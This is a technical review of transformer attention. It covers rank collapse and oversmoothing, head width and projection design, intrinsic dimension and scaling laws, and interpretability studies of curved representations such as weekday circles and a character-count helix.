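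Another modification had a larger effect, at least in the older GPT-2 design. Masumura and Taki (2025), in *On the Role of Hidden States of Modern Hopfield Network in Transformer*, found that many pairs of tokens in a GPT-2 model trained on WikiText-103 had a cosine similarity close to 1. They let each layer combine its attention scores with a running average of the scores from earlier layers. Similarity fell sharply, and the perplexity of the smaller of two GPT-2 models fell from 22.87 to 20.70. In a model with Llama's more recent design, perplexity fell only from 14.49 to 14.29. The change also altered the balance between attention and the skip connection, so we can't attribute the whole improvement to the shared scores.

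### When attention sharpens instead

Attention multiplies its averages by value and output matrices before the skip connection adds them to the tokens. Dovonon, Bronstein and Kusner (2024), in *Setting the Record Straight on Transformer Oversmoothing*, showed that these matrices can reverse the effect. They studied the update

$$X'=X+AXW$$

in which $W$ is the product of the value and output matrices, and $A$ and $W$ are the same in every layer. If $A$ has an eigenvalue $a$ and $W$ has an eigenvalue $w$, each layer multiplies the corresponding pattern by $1+aw$.

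If each token has only one number, then $W$ is a single number $w$. With $w=0.5$, the values (9, 3, 0) become (12.15, 4.95, 0.90). Their range grows from 9 to 11.25, but their mean grows faster, from 4 to 6, so the tokens become more alike relative to their size. With $w=-0.5$, the layer subtracts half of each average, and the original values become (5.85, 1.05, −0.90). Their range is now more than three times their mean, up from 2.25 times, so the layer acts as a sharpening filter. Dovonon and colleagues proved that in their simplified model, smoothing dominates in the long run if all eigenvalues of $W$ are positive, and differences persist if they all lie between −1 and 0. Those differences can still fit on a single line, so the matrix of token vectors can have rank 1 even though the tokens aren't identical.

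They also measured trained models. Tokens grew more alike with depth in image models trained on ImageNet, but less alike in a small model trained on CIFAR-100, another set of labelled images. In a small BERT model, similarity rose and fell. Restricting the signs of the eigenvalues had the expected effect on CIFAR-100 but little effect on two of the three measures on ImageNet. So the eigenvalues, which determine the outcome in the simplified model, are only one influence in a real model. The researchers suspect that negative gains in the normalisation step, which can reverse the effect again, explain some of the mismatch.

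More smoothing isn't necessarily worse, either. In a workshop version of the same study, Dovonon and colleagues reported that on some tasks smoothing does not harm generalisation as models get deeper. *Laplacian Heads Improve Transformers by Smoothing Token Representations* (2026) uses modified heads to move tokens into arrangements that benefit the task, which can involve collapse. Collapse could plausibly help in a task such as image classification, where the model gives one answer for the whole input and can discard differences between its parts. In the experiments with frozen attention matrices, even fixed random mixing was good enough for judging reviews.

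Similarity between tokens appears to harm retrieval. *ShiftRAG* (2026) examined four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, including Llama 3.1 8B, in order to use their internal vectors to find relevant documents. Tokens generally became more similar with depth, and the effective rank, a measure of how many directions the vectors use, fell or stayed low. These models still write fluent text. A low effective rank can also be misleading, because a single very long vector can dominate the measure while the other tokens remain distinct.

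### Clusters before collapse

A kernel smoother with a narrow bandwidth averages mostly over similar tokens, so it can merge near-duplicates long before it merges everything. *A Mathematical Perspective on Transformers* (Geshkovski, Letrouit and colleagues, 2023) treats tokens as particles on a sphere and depth as time. Each particle moves towards a weighted average of all the particles, with weights proportional to $e^{\beta\,x_i\cdot x_j}$. A larger $\beta$ makes the bandwidth narrower. In the simulations, the particles quickly formed a few clusters, which then merged in pairs, much more slowly, until all the particles had reached the same point.

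The exponential explains why the clusters last. If two clusters are at right angles and $\beta=10$, a token gives each member of the other cluster only $e^{-10}$, or about 1/22,000, of the weight it gives each member of its own. Since the token is already at its own cluster, only the other cluster's pull can move it, and that pull is so weak that the token drifts very slowly. A network with a few dozen layers may end long before the clusters merge. In that case smoothing would remove small differences within groups and preserve the large differences between them, which is much closer to useful noise reduction than complete collapse is.

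The simplified model has one head, no feed-forward blocks, and identity matrices in place of the learned ones. Geshkovski and colleagues looked for the same behaviour in a trained ALBERT model, using one paragraph from Wikipedia. The number of token pairs with a similarity near 1 grew towards the last of the model's 24 layers, and the effect was stronger when they ran it for 48. ALBERT fits the theory unusually well because it uses the same parameters in every layer. A typical language model learns different parameters for each layer, so a later layer could separate tokens that an earlier one had drawn together, provided they still differed slightly.

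### Which parts of the layer resist collapse?

Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas found that skip connections are crucial for preventing collapse, feed-forward blocks help and normalisation plays no role. Cirrincione (2026) assigns the roles differently in *Rank, Head-Channel Non-Identifiability, and Symmetry Breaking*. Under mild conditions, normalising the tokens doesn't change the number of independent directions in which they differ. Skip connections obstruct collapse by themselves, because adding attention's output to a token matrix with less than full rank raises the rank for almost every input. The feed-forward block is needed instead to supply features that attention can't compute.

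The result about skip connections is limited because it concerns exact rank, which counts even the tiniest difference. *Training Communication-Efficient Mixture-of-Experts Language Models with Layer Re-Configuration* (2026) reports on models of about 370 million parameters that had seven attention layers in a row, with skip connections between them. At the higher of two learning rates, the stable rank in the early layers fell close to 1 and training was unstable. Models with Mamba-2 layers, which mix tokens through a running summary instead of softmax attention, kept a much higher rank. So skip connections may prevent exact collapse without preventing a harmful near-collapse.

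Once the attention weights are set, a head's output is a linear function of the token vectors, and the feed-forward block adds nonlinear functions of each token's own vector. Cirrincione goes further and says the feed-forward block adds directions outside the span of the original token vectors, which no stack of attention layers can produce. Taken literally, this is too strong, because attention's value and output matrices can also turn a vector in a direction outside that span. If two tokens have become identical, the feed-forward block gives them identical outputs and can't separate them again.

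The effect of normalisation on collapse is still disputed. Wu, Ajorlou and colleagues (2024) proved in *On the Role of Attention Masks and LayerNorm in Transformers* that tokens still converge when a mask hides later tokens, though limiting attention to nearby tokens slows the process. With normalisation, the tokens still collapse for certain kinds of value matrices, but for others they can settle into arrangements of any rank from one to full. This is compatible with Cirrincione's theorem about a single normalisation step, since a step that preserves rank still changes the vectors' lengths and therefore what the next layer computes. But it counts against the stronger conclusion that normalisation has no effect on collapse over many layers.

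### Attention fixed on a few tokens

Very selective attention avoids averaging everything together, but it causes a different failure called entropy collapse. Entropy here measures how evenly attention spreads its weight. When it is very low, each token draws on only one or a few others, and before training, random matrices determine which ones. It is then very hard for gradient descent to move the weight to more useful tokens.

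Giorlandino and Goldt (2025), in *Two Failure Modes of Deep Transformers and How to Avoid Them*, worked out when each failure occurs in an untrained transformer. If the scores are random, with standard deviation $s$, the exponentials of $T$ scores add up to about $Te^{s^2/2}$. The largest score is about $s\sqrt{2\ln T}$. Its exponential becomes as large as that whole sum when

$$s=\sqrt{2\ln T}$$

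For unrelated tokens of standard size, this critical value separates the two failures. It is about 3.7 with 1,000 tokens and about 4.8 with 100,000. Below it, attention spreads its weight widely, and above it, a few tokens take most of the weight. In sequences of realistic length, the change is gradual and begins at around half the critical value.

This gives a more precise reason for dividing scores by $\sqrt d$. Without the division, Llama's scores would have a standard deviation of about 11, far above the boundary. Dividing reduces it to 1, where attention starts out close to a plain average. This risks rank collapse, which the skip connections have to prevent.

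How strong they must be follows from a short formula. Let $\rho$ be the average cosine similarity between tokens and $Y$ the sum of the squared attention weights, which is $1/T$ for a plain average and 1 if a single token has all the weight. If the skip connection multiplies its input by $\alpha$ before adding it, and the value matrix roughly preserves length, one attention step changes the similarity to

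$$\rho'=\frac{(1+\alpha^2)\,\rho}{\alpha^2+\rho+(1-\rho)Y}$$

Starting from a similarity of 0.10 among 1,000 tokens, with a plain average and no feed-forward blocks, this gives:

| Strength of skip connection, $\alpha$ | After 1 layer | After 5 layers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.18 | 0.78 |
| 3 | 0.11 | 0.16 |

In one layer, the ordinary skip connection, with $\alpha=1$, keeps similarity much lower than it would be without one. Similarity still rises with depth, so deeper models need stronger skip connections.

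Giorlandino and Goldt combined this with the effects of feed-forward blocks and normalisation to draw a map of initial settings, with the scale of the query and key matrices on one axis and the strength of the skip connections around attention on the other. If the scale is too large, the model is in the region of entropy collapse, however strong the skip connections are. If the scale is small but the skip connections are weak, it is in the region of rank collapse. Training works when the query and key matrices are small and the skip connections are strong. They tested the map by training 60-layer BERT models on TinyStories from two starting points in each region. The models that started in either region of collapse failed to train, as predicted.

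The same theory predicts that normalising before each block delays rank collapse compared with normalising after each addition. It also suggests a simple correction: subtracting the average of the value vectors from attention's output. In preliminary tests, 30-layer models with this correction could train from settings where ordinary attention failed. However, the map only describes models before training, and its formulas assume very long sequences in which every token can draw on every other. In models that hide later tokens, early tokens have little to average over, so collapse sets in mainly at later positions. Skip connections also help gradient descent by improving the conditioning of the matrices involved, so trainability alone doesn't show that preventing collapse is their main benefit.

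### What smoothing leaves unexplained

Trained language models often concentrate attention on one token and still work well. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) examines how they give a large share of attention to the first token of the text, whatever it is. That token's value vectors are unusually short, so a head that gives it 95% of the weight adds very little to the other tokens. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025) argues that this is useful because it makes some heads inactive, which slows the mixing of tokens. Concentration can thus be a learned way to turn smoothing off, though it is harmful when random starting values impose it before training.

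So a working transformer needs some smoothing, along with ways to limit it. Attention combines information from different tokens, while skip connections preserve each token's own vector, value matrices can turn averaging into subtraction, and some heads can do almost nothing. From attention alone, we would expect deep transformers to fail, and without skip connections they do. Smoothing describes one operation in the layer well, but the layer's success depends on how the other parts limit it. In the more recent designs tested here, further measures against smoothing brought only small gains, which suggests that ordinary training already strikes a fairly good balance.

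## What do the low-dimensional projections do?

Attention averages over tokens according to their similarity, which each head computes from a small part of the information in each token's vector. In Llama 3.1 8B, the matrix $W_Q^TW_K$ that a head uses to compare tokens has 4,096 rows and columns but a rank of at most 128, because queries and keys have only 128 entries. Its two factors have $2\times128\times4{,}096$, or about 1.05 million, parameters, one sixteenth as many as the 16.8 million in an unrestricted matrix of the same size. Unrestricted matrices for all 32 heads would take 537 million parameters per layer, roughly two and a half times as many as the whole layer has now. That saving alone could justify the projections, but it is less clear whether discarding most of each vector also improves the model.

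### What a head can ignore

A token's vector can change along at least 3,968 independent directions without changing its key. A head can therefore compare tokens on one property, whatever else their vectors contain. Menary, Kaski and Freitas (2024), in *Transformer Normalisation Layers and the Independence of Semantic Subspaces*, illustrate this with the two steps of an induction head. The first head compares only positions to mark each token with its predecessor, and a later head compares only words to find a matching mark. Together they can continue "Harry" with "Potter" after the pair has appeared once in the context, even if the two words never occurred together in the training text.

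One head couldn't easily match tokens by position and by word separately. It has a single set of attention weights, so if it added a position score to a word score, a token that matched fairly well on both could get more weight than a token that matched perfectly on one. Separate heads have their own projection matrices and attention weights, so they can use different parts of the same vector.

Normalisation partly undoes this separation. Suppose the part of a vector that encodes position has length 3, and the part that encodes the word has length 4 and is at right angles to it. The whole vector has length 5, and dividing by that length shrinks the position part to 0.6. If another word's part has length 6, the position part shrinks to 0.45 instead. A head that uses only position now gets a key that is a quarter shorter, because of a word it was supposed to ignore. If the right token had a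 score of 10 and its nearest rival 9, the score of 10 would fall to 7.5 and the rival would win. (Rescaling a query is less serious, since it changes how sharply the weights fall but not which token comes first.)

Menary and colleagues proved that the parts stay independent only if each has a fixed length and all are at right angles to one another. They then trained small transformers on addition problems to see how much this matters. Of the vectors that heads gave weight to, 90% had lengths within about 20% of the median, so the model came fairly close to the required arrangement. When they randomly changed the lengths of queries and keys by about 11%, 1% of the sharply focused attention patterns switched to a different token.

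They added that noise themselves, so the experiment doesn't show that interference occurs in ordinary use. Their remedy, normalising queries, keys and values after the projection, removes the strict requirement, but it was less accurate than the usual design, scoring 91.0% against 91.4% on familiar problems and 46.8% against 66.7% on more complex ones. Interference may be a real drawback of normalisation, but removing the interference didn't help in this test.

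### How narrow can a head be?

Bhojanapalli, Yun and colleagues (2020), in *Low-Rank Bottleneck in Multi-head Attention Models*, argued that heads were often too narrow. For $n$ tokens, a head produces an $n$ by $n$ table of scores, and the rank of that table can't exceed the head's width. They proved that a head at least as wide as the sequence is long can produce any pattern of positive weights, provided the token vectors are linearly independent. A narrower head can't always do so. In BERT-large, splitting the same 1,024 dimensions into 32 heads instead of 8 lowered the F1 score on a question-answering test from 90.9 to 90.5. They recommended setting the head width to the sequence length, which was 128 tokens for most of BERT's training.

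Llama 3.1 8B accepts about 128,000 tokens but has a head size of only 128, so a useful head evidently doesn't need to be able to produce every attention pattern. *On the Benefits of Rank in Attention Layers* (Amsel, Yehudai and Bruna, 2024) cites a proof that, for $n$ tokens, a head size of about $\log n$ is enough for any sparse pattern, in which each token draws on only a few others. *Performance-Efficiency Tradeoffs in Transformers* (2025) finds that wider heads bring diminishing returns, particularly on long sequences.

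Amsel and colleagues also found a task that narrow heads do badly, which is to return whichever of a set of random points on a sphere in $d$ dimensions is nearest to a query point. One head of full width $d$ can do this for any number of points. With heads of width $r$, a single layer needs roughly $(d/r)^{1/\epsilon}$ of them to reduce the relative squared error to $\epsilon$. Extra heads are a poor substitute for width because each applies its own softmax before the layer adds the results. If the layer added the heads' scores before applying a softmax, 32 heads of size 128 would amount to one full-width comparison.

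In one set of experiments, transformers had to find the farthest of 16 points in 64 dimensions. One-layer transformers learned the task with full-width heads, but not with heads of width 32, even when they had 128 of them. Adding layers reduced the gap but didn't close it, and the narrow heads did worse as the number of points grew. However, the points were spread evenly over a sphere, which is the worst case for a projection because every direction matters equally. We can infer little about text from this result unless the similarity of tokens also depends on thousands of directions at once.

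A fixed vocabulary is a much easier case, and there several narrow heads can beat one wide head. Adler (2025), in *A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention*, gave each of $m$ items one partner that attention had to find. The items have random vectors in $D$ dimensions, and with more items than dimensions, those vectors overlap. In Adler's construction, a head of width $d_k$ that handles $B$ pairs produces a signal proportional to $d_k$ and noise of about

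$$\frac{B}{D}\sqrt{d_k\log m}$$

For the signal to exceed the noise, $d_k$ must be at least some constant times $(B/D)^2\log m$. A single head that handles all the pairs has $B=m$, so it needs a width of about $(m/D)^2\log m$. If $m/D$ heads handle $D$ pairs each, each head needs a width of only about $\log m$, for a total of about $(m/D)\log m$. With eight times as many items as dimensions, the single head needs about eight times the total width of the smaller heads.

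Trained single-layer models with up to 512 items followed this formula closely. At the smallest total width that worked, the heads had between 5 and 24 dimensions. Using several heads still worked better than using one when Adler added a softmax and then tested a full transformer layer with GPT-2's token vectors. The theory doesn't rule out a better single-head design, but it gives a reason to use many heads even when each token needs information from only one other token. This bears on Shalizi's question of why several smoothers work better than one.

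Neither result determines how many heads a real language model should have. Boya, Bandaru and colleagues (2026), in *Choosing the Number of Attention Heads from Intrinsic Dimension*, set the number from an estimate of how many dimensions the token vectors use. Their 10-head model matched a 32-head one, but only on two small classification tasks, and they know of no formal link between the number of heads and this dimension. *Through the Bottleneck* (2026) studied a model that derives all keys and values from a shared vector of 128 entries, and found that 46% of the available dimensions accounted for 99% of the sum of squared singular values. Cutting the rest would be risky, since loss rose sharply when *Q-First* cut a model's query and key matrices to their apparent rank.

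### Merging and removing projections

If the projections pick out useful directions, we might expect a model to perform worse with fewer of them. In *Do Transformers Need Three Projections?*, Kayyam, Gopal and Lewis (2026) trained models that used the same matrix for two or all three of the query, key and value projections.

| Matrices | Perplexity on text (lower is better) | Reversing a list | Classifying images (TinyImageNet) |
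|---|---|---|---|
| All separate | 5.11 | 52.9% | 33.1% |
| Key = value | 5.27 | 51.0% | 33.4% |
| Query = key | 5.36 | 47.5% | 33.9% |
| Query = key = value | 6.41 | 29.5% | 38.1% |

Sharing keys and values raised perplexity by 3.1% in language models with about 300 million parameters, and by 2.5% at 1.2 billion. Kayyam and colleagues explain the pattern by whether attention scores can differ by direction. If queries equal keys, the score between two tokens is the same in both directions, and each token tends to score highly with itself. That suits images better than reversing a list, where each position needs the content of one particular other position. Sharing keys and values still lets the scores differ by direction. In models without sharing, the key and value matrices were already fairly similar, with a cosine similarity of 0.73, compared with 0.42 for queries and keys.

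The ranking is more trustworthy than the numbers. A perplexity of 5 is surprisingly low for models of this size trained on 10 billion tokens, and the larger models scored close to chance on most of the benchmarks, so those scores aren't evidence that merging is harmless. The image result comes from a single run. Tsai and colleagues found that sharing queries and keys barely hurt performance, but their kernel had a separate, asymmetric factor for position.

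He and Hofmann (2023), in *Simplifying Transformer Blocks*, effectively removed nearly all the value and output matrices by fixing them to the identity, which leaves a vector unchanged. In an 18-layer model trained on code, the loss was 1.178, compared with 1.194 when the matrices could learn. Both models replaced the skip connections around attention with a modified attention in which each token initially kept its own vector. With the skip connections restored, the learned matrices did better.

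Karbevski and Mijoski (2026), in *W_K, W_V is Probably All You Need*, removed the query matrix and kept the skip connections. Their theory uses a change of coordinates. Let $W$ be the square matrix formed by stacking all the heads' query matrices. If the layer received $z'=Wz$ instead of $z$, the queries would be the entries of $z'$, and replacing $W_K$ and $W_V$ with $W_KW^{-1}$ and $W_VW^{-1}$ would keep the output identical. Without normalisation, the rest of the network can always supply $z'$ to one chosen layer. It generally can't do so for every layer, because the skip connections carry the same vector from layer to layer and each layer would need its own $W$. The proof for all layers at once requires either removing the skip connection around the feed-forward block or using the same parameters in every layer.

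The full design still worked in practice. With 12 layers, a vector length of 768 and 29.5 billion training tokens of web text, the model without query matrices matched the standard model's loss of 2.944, despite having 8% fewer parameters outside the token table. Standard models with about as few parameters reached 2.955 and 2.956. Moving the saved parameters to the feed-forward blocks lowered the loss to 2.929. But Karbevski and Mijoski trained each model only once. They also left the standard model's learning rate at its usual setting while using rates about three to four times as high for the modified models, so some of the advantage may come from tuning.

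These experiments remove a learned matrix but keep the projection. With an identity query matrix, each of the 12 heads takes a fixed slice of 64 of the vector's 768 entries as its query. The earlier layers can learn to put the relevant information in that slice, much as the token vectors adapted to the random matrices in Dong and colleagues' frozen models. So a head apparently needs low-dimensional projections, but it doesn't have to learn all of them.

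### Why few dimensions make learning easier

There is also a statistical argument for low dimensions, which concerns success on unseen text. Suppose we want to learn a smooth function from $n$ noisy examples spread over a $d$-dimensional cube. We divide the cube into cells of side $\delta$ and predict the average value in each cell. The function varies within a cell, which adds a squared error of about $\delta^2$. Each cell contains about $n\delta^d$ examples, so noise adds about $1/(n\delta^d)$. The two errors balance when $\delta^{2+d}=1/n$, and the squared error is then about

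$$n^{-2/(2+d)}$$

Halving this error would take $2^{2049}$ times as much data with $d=4{,}096$, but only about 360 times as much with $d=15$. If the examples lie near a 15-dimensional surface inside the larger space, only the cells that touch the surface matter, so the 15-dimensional figure applies. Mathematicians call such a surface a manifold and $d$ its intrinsic dimension.

Havrilla and Liao (2024), in *Understanding Scaling Laws with Statistical and Approximation Theory for Transformer Neural Networks*, proved a bound with this exponent for transformers, apart from logarithmic factors. They also showed that the squared error can fall with network size $N$ as $N^{-2/d}$. To test the theory, they estimated $d$ from the final-layer vectors of trained models, using how quickly the number of neighbours grows with distance from a point. Estimates for web text were mostly between 13 and 20.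 They also trained models with 125 million parameters on different amounts of web text, database code and children's stories. The test loss fell with exponents between 0.10 and 0.15, within 0.02 of the predictions. The children's stories had the lowest estimated dimension, and loss on them fell fastest, as the theory predicts.

The prediction for model size was less accurate. An intrinsic dimension of 15.6, one of their estimates for web text, gives an exponent of 0.13, but the measured exponent for GPT-2 is 0.076.

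Even the good match for data is hard to interpret. The theory describes an error that falls to zero, but the loss on text can't fall that far because the next word is partly unpredictable. Havrilla and Liao fitted the total loss. The data exponent they quote for the language model Chinchilla is 0.28, which would imply a dimension of about 5, but it comes from a fit that first subtracts the unavoidable part of the loss. GPT-2's exponent of 0.095, from a fit without that subtraction, would imply 19. The dimension estimate also comes from a trained model's vectors, so it depends on what the model has learned to discard as well as on the text.

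The proof also doesn't describe a realistic transformer. It divides the surface into small patches, projects each patch onto flat coordinates and approximates the function there. The number of heads grows as $n^{d/(2+d)}$, which for $d=15$ and a billion examples is nearly 100 million, ignoring constant factors. Earlier theorems gave comparable rates for feed-forward and convolutional networks, so the argument can't explain why transformers do better than those. A 15-dimensional surface can also bend through all 4,096 dimensions, and then no linear projection to 15 would preserve it. Trained models do appear to contain curved arrangements of this kind. The low intrinsic dimension therefore helps to explain why learning from a finite amount of text is possible, but it doesn't determine how wide a head should be.

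### Layers derived from denoising

A more direct link between projection and the transformer's design starts from flat subspaces. Suppose a token's vector lies in a 128-dimensional subspace, plus noise spread evenly over all 4,096 dimensions. Projecting the vector onto the subspace keeps the signal and removes 97% of the noise's squared length. If there are several possible subspaces with perpendicular unit directions $U_h$, all equally likely, and the signal and noise are Gaussian with variances 1 and $\sigma^2$ per direction, the best estimate of the clean vector is

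$$\hat x=\frac{1}{1+\sigma^2}\sum_hw_h\,U_hU_h^Tx,\qquad w_h\propto\exp\!\left(\frac{\|U_h^Tx\|^2}{2\sigma^2(1+\sigma^2)}\right)$$

This looks a lot like a layer with several heads. Each head projects the vector down with $U_h^T$ and back up with $U_h$, and a softmax supplies the weights. But this softmax weights different subspaces for a single token, rather than different tokens as in attention.

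In 2023 Yaodong Yu, Yi Ma and colleagues derived an entire transformer, CRATE, from a related idea. Its layers are designed to compress all the tokens towards a set of subspaces and then make their coordinates sparse. An approximate gradient step on the compression objective compares tokens with one another, and the designers turned those comparisons into weights with a softmax. A sparsifying step replaces the feed-forward block. On images, CRATE came close to standard transformers of similar size but was somewhat less accurate.

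CRATE is more restricted than a standard layer because each head uses the same matrix for queries, keys and values, and its transpose for the output. Kayyam and colleagues' merged model also uses one matrix for queries, keys and values, but doesn't require the output matrix to be its transpose. The merged model had the best score on TinyImageNet and by far the worst perplexity on text. Denoising onto subspaces thus seems a plausible account of what attention does with images. For language, this account leaves out the asymmetry between queries and keys, which evidently matters a good deal.

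### A lookup table can have short keys too

Low-dimensional projections are compatible with the lookup-table view, because a table that discards 97% of the dimensions of its search term can still find the right entry very reliably using short keys. Suppose every entry has a random code of 128 numbers, each 1 or −1. A code's dot product with itself is 128, while its dot product with a different code averages 0, with a standard deviation of about 11. The chance that any of a million other codes scores 64 or more is below 1%. Adler's construction uses random codes of this kind, and the length they need grows only with the logarithm of the number of entries.

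Models can also learn to use short keys for strict lookups. *Latest Exact Match Attention* (2026) trained language models whose attention relies on exact matches, with head sizes of 8, 16 and 32. The gap in loss between the best and worst head size shrank from 0.22 nats in models with 29 million parameters to 0.02 in models with 309 million. Narrower heads still held fewer entries, as expected if fewer distinct keys are available.

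The statistical argument doesn't rule out a lookup table either. The cells in the derivation above form a table with one averaged value per cell, and its error falls at the rate Havrilla and Liao proved for transformers. Discarding irrelevant dimensions makes a table more useful, because one entry can then serve many inputs that differ only in those dimensions. The case against a literal table has to rest on how a layer combines its entries, as in the feed-forward blocks whose output matched none of the entries' top tokens. The length of the keys has little effect on how the entries are combined.

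## Do trained models arrange what they know on curves and surfaces?

Some concepts don't fit on a straight line. The days of the week repeat, so Sunday is as close to Monday as Monday is to Tuesday. If we run many sentences about each day through Llama 3.1 8B and average the vectors at the day's name, we get seven points in a space of 4,096 dimensions. The points form a circle in calendar order when projected onto the right plane. Engels and colleagues described this circle in language models, and a similar one for the months.

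A circle is a one-dimensional manifold because any short piece of it looks like a piece of a line. A single number, the angle, gives a position on it, even though the whole circle needs two dimensions to contain it. A representation manifold is a curve or surface that contains a model's vectors for the different values of one concept. Researchers have reported such shapes for colours, years, places and numbers. It is harder to establish whether the shapes mean anything and whether the model computes with them.

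### Distance along the curve

Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, proposed that distances along such a shape match distances between the concepts. They treat a concept as a set of values with a distance between any two. For dates, the distance is the number of days between them, going the shorter way round the year. They assume that each value has its own direction in the model's space, and that for nearby values at distance $\delta$, the cosine similarity is a smooth, decreasing function $g(\delta^2)$ with $g(0)=1$. For two vectors $u$ and $u'$ of length 1,

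$$\|u-u'\|^2=2-2\,g(\delta^2)\approx-2g'(0)\,\delta^2$$

The length of a small step along the curve is therefore a fixed multiple of the distance between the concepts. The same multiple holds for longer paths, which are sums of small steps, so distance along the curve matches distance between concepts up to a choice of unit. Straight-line distances may not match, because a straight line cuts across the bend.

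Modell and colleagues tested this on colours and dates with an OpenAI model that turns a text into a single vector, and on years of the twentieth century with layer 7 of GPT-2. They estimated distances along each shape by adding up the steps between neighbouring points. For dates, these distances had a correlation of 0.97 with distances on the calendar. Colours lay in a loop in the order of the colour wheel, but the match in distances was weaker. The years lay almost perfectly in order, but recent years were further apart, so the distances did not match the number of years between them. When they measured time by the logarithm of the number of years before 2019, when GPT-2 came out, the correlation was 0.99. On that scale, the decade from 1989 to 1999 is more than four times as long as the one from 1900 to 1910.

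The result for years is weaker support than the figure suggests, because the researchers chose the logarithmic scale after the obvious one had failed. Many curves would fit given enough freedom to choose how distance is measured. The colours and dates also matched only after the researchers had reduced the vectors to a few dimensions, and the dimensions they left out often had a clear structure too.

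### Circles from word counts

These shapes can arise from very simple statistics. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, studied word embedding models, which learn one vector per word from how often pairs of words occur near each other. How often two months occur together, compared with chance, depends almost entirely on the interval between them. In a 12 by 12 table of these values, each row is the previous row shifted by one place. The eigenvectors of such a matrix are waves around the year, and the strongest waves become the coordinates of the word vectors. For month $m$, the two slowest waves give

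$$\big(\cos(2\pi m/12),\ \sin(2\pi m/12)\big)$$

which is a circle. Faster waves have smaller amplitudes and add ripples in further dimensions. The predicted curves closely matched the vectors of word embedding models trained on Wikipedia, and those inside large language models. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) extends the proof to other symmetries, including those of musical chords.

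A circle of months is not evidence that a model has learned more than the statistics of its text. The circle summarises those statistics and can fill gaps in them. Karkada and colleagues removed every sentence that mentioned two months, so a table of counts for pairs of months would have been empty. The circle still appeared, because many other words also vary with the time of year.

### Counting characters on a curve

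If shapes can arise simply from patterns in the text, a model may contain one without using it. The most detailed evidence that a model computes with a shape comes from *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025), which studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku places line breaks in fixed-width text, such as old emails. A line should break just before the first word that would not fit. The model has to infer the width from earlier lines, count the characters in the current line and compare the remaining space with the length of the next word, although tokens carry no information about their length.

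Gurnee and colleagues wrapped prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters and averaged the vectors after an early layer for each character count from 1 to 150. Six dimensions accounted for 95% of the variance among the 150 averages, which lay along a curve like a helix. On a straight line, neighbouring counts would be hard to tell apart unless the vectors for high counts became very long. Giving each count its own perpendicular direction would use 150 dimensions.

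The curve also makes it possible to compare two counts. The vector at the end of an earlier line encodes that line's width $k$ on a similar curve. Suppose for simplicity that both curves are circles, with count $i$ at angle $i\theta$ and width $k$ at angle $k\theta$. An attention head can use its query and key matrices to rotate one circle by $\epsilon\theta$ before taking the dot product, so the score is

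$$\cos\big((k-i-\epsilon)\,\theta\big)$$

The score is highest when exactly $\epsilon$ characters remain, whatever the width of the text. If the counts lay on a straight line, the score would be proportional to $ik$, which keeps rising instead of peaking there. Gurnee and colleagues found heads in Claude's weights that shift one curve against the other in this way. Several heads with different shifts work together, because one of them alone would give similar outputs for 5 and 17 remaining characters.

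The layers near the end of the network represent the number of remaining characters and the length of the next word along almost perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary can separate the words that fit from those that don't.

Three interventions support this account. When Gurnee and colleagues deleted the subspace containing the curve, the loss rose sharply only where the next token was a line break. Next, they took a line of 42 characters where the next word, "aluminum", was too long to fit. They subtracted the average vector for 42 characters and added the average for another count, which changed whether the model broke the line. Changing only the six dimensions of the curve was enough. Finally, they inserted "@@", which marks positions in records of code changes. Some of the counting heads then gave weight to "@@" as well as to the previous line break, and the model no longer reliably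 predicted the next one. Most of the 180 character pairs they tried had only a moderate effect, and pairs that drew more attention away from the previous line break disrupted the prediction more.

The first two interventions show that the model uses the information in these six dimensions, but they would probably also have worked with 150 unconnected points. The evidence that the model uses the curve itself is the rotation in the heads' weights. But an equally accurate description uses ten features, each active for a range of counts such as 35 to 55, much like the overlapping entries of a soft lookup table. Gurnee and colleagues regard the two descriptions as equivalent and prefer the curve because it makes the computation easier to follow.

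T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) looked for the same curve in openly available models. Llama 3.1 8B has a clear helix in its fifth layer. The largest GPT-2 model predicted only 20% of line breaks correctly, while a Pythia model with 410 million parameters predicted 64%, so the skill seems to depend more on the training text than on size. The study measured only correlations. It also wrapped every text at 150 characters, and the helix made one turn about every 155 characters, so the turn length may reflect the test more than the models.

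### A circle of months that Llama doesn't use

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found in *Arithmetic in the Wild* that Llama 3.1 8B works out which month comes six months after August by adding 6 and 8 to get 14, then converting 14 to February. It does this instead of rotating the circle of months by half a turn, which would also give the answer.

They showed this by copying part of the model's internal vector from the question about August into an ordinary addition problem. Across all such questions about months, the model output the expected sum, or that sum plus 100, in more than 60% of cases, and never output a month. The addition happens in layer 18, but a circle for the answer doesn't appear at that position until layers 22 to 25. Just 28 hidden units in layer 18's feed-forward block do the addition for months, weekdays, hours and plain numbers.

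These units use circles with periods such as 2, 5 and 10, which suit decimal arithmetic. On the circle with period 10, for example, 14 and 24 share a position. Feucht and colleagues could change the answer by moving the vector around these circles, although they had to amplify the change tenfold. Llama therefore appears to compute with curved shapes in this task, but not with the circle that seems most natural for it.

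### A ring or seven points?

Calling the weekdays a circle also suggests that the positions between two days mean something. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) found some support for this in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*. They fitted a smooth curve through the seven weekday points in layer 28 of Llama's 32, then replaced the model's vector with successive points along the curve. The most probable answer moved from Monday to Tuesday to Wednesday. When they followed a straight line between two days instead, the probability jumped between days that were not neighbours. For people's ages, differences between the model's output probabilities had a correlation of 0.999 with distances along the curve and 0.36 with straight-line distances.

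Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, made a similar change in layer 2, which left many more layers to process it. Equal steps along the curve had little effect near each day and a large effect between days, as if the model were switching among seven separate states.

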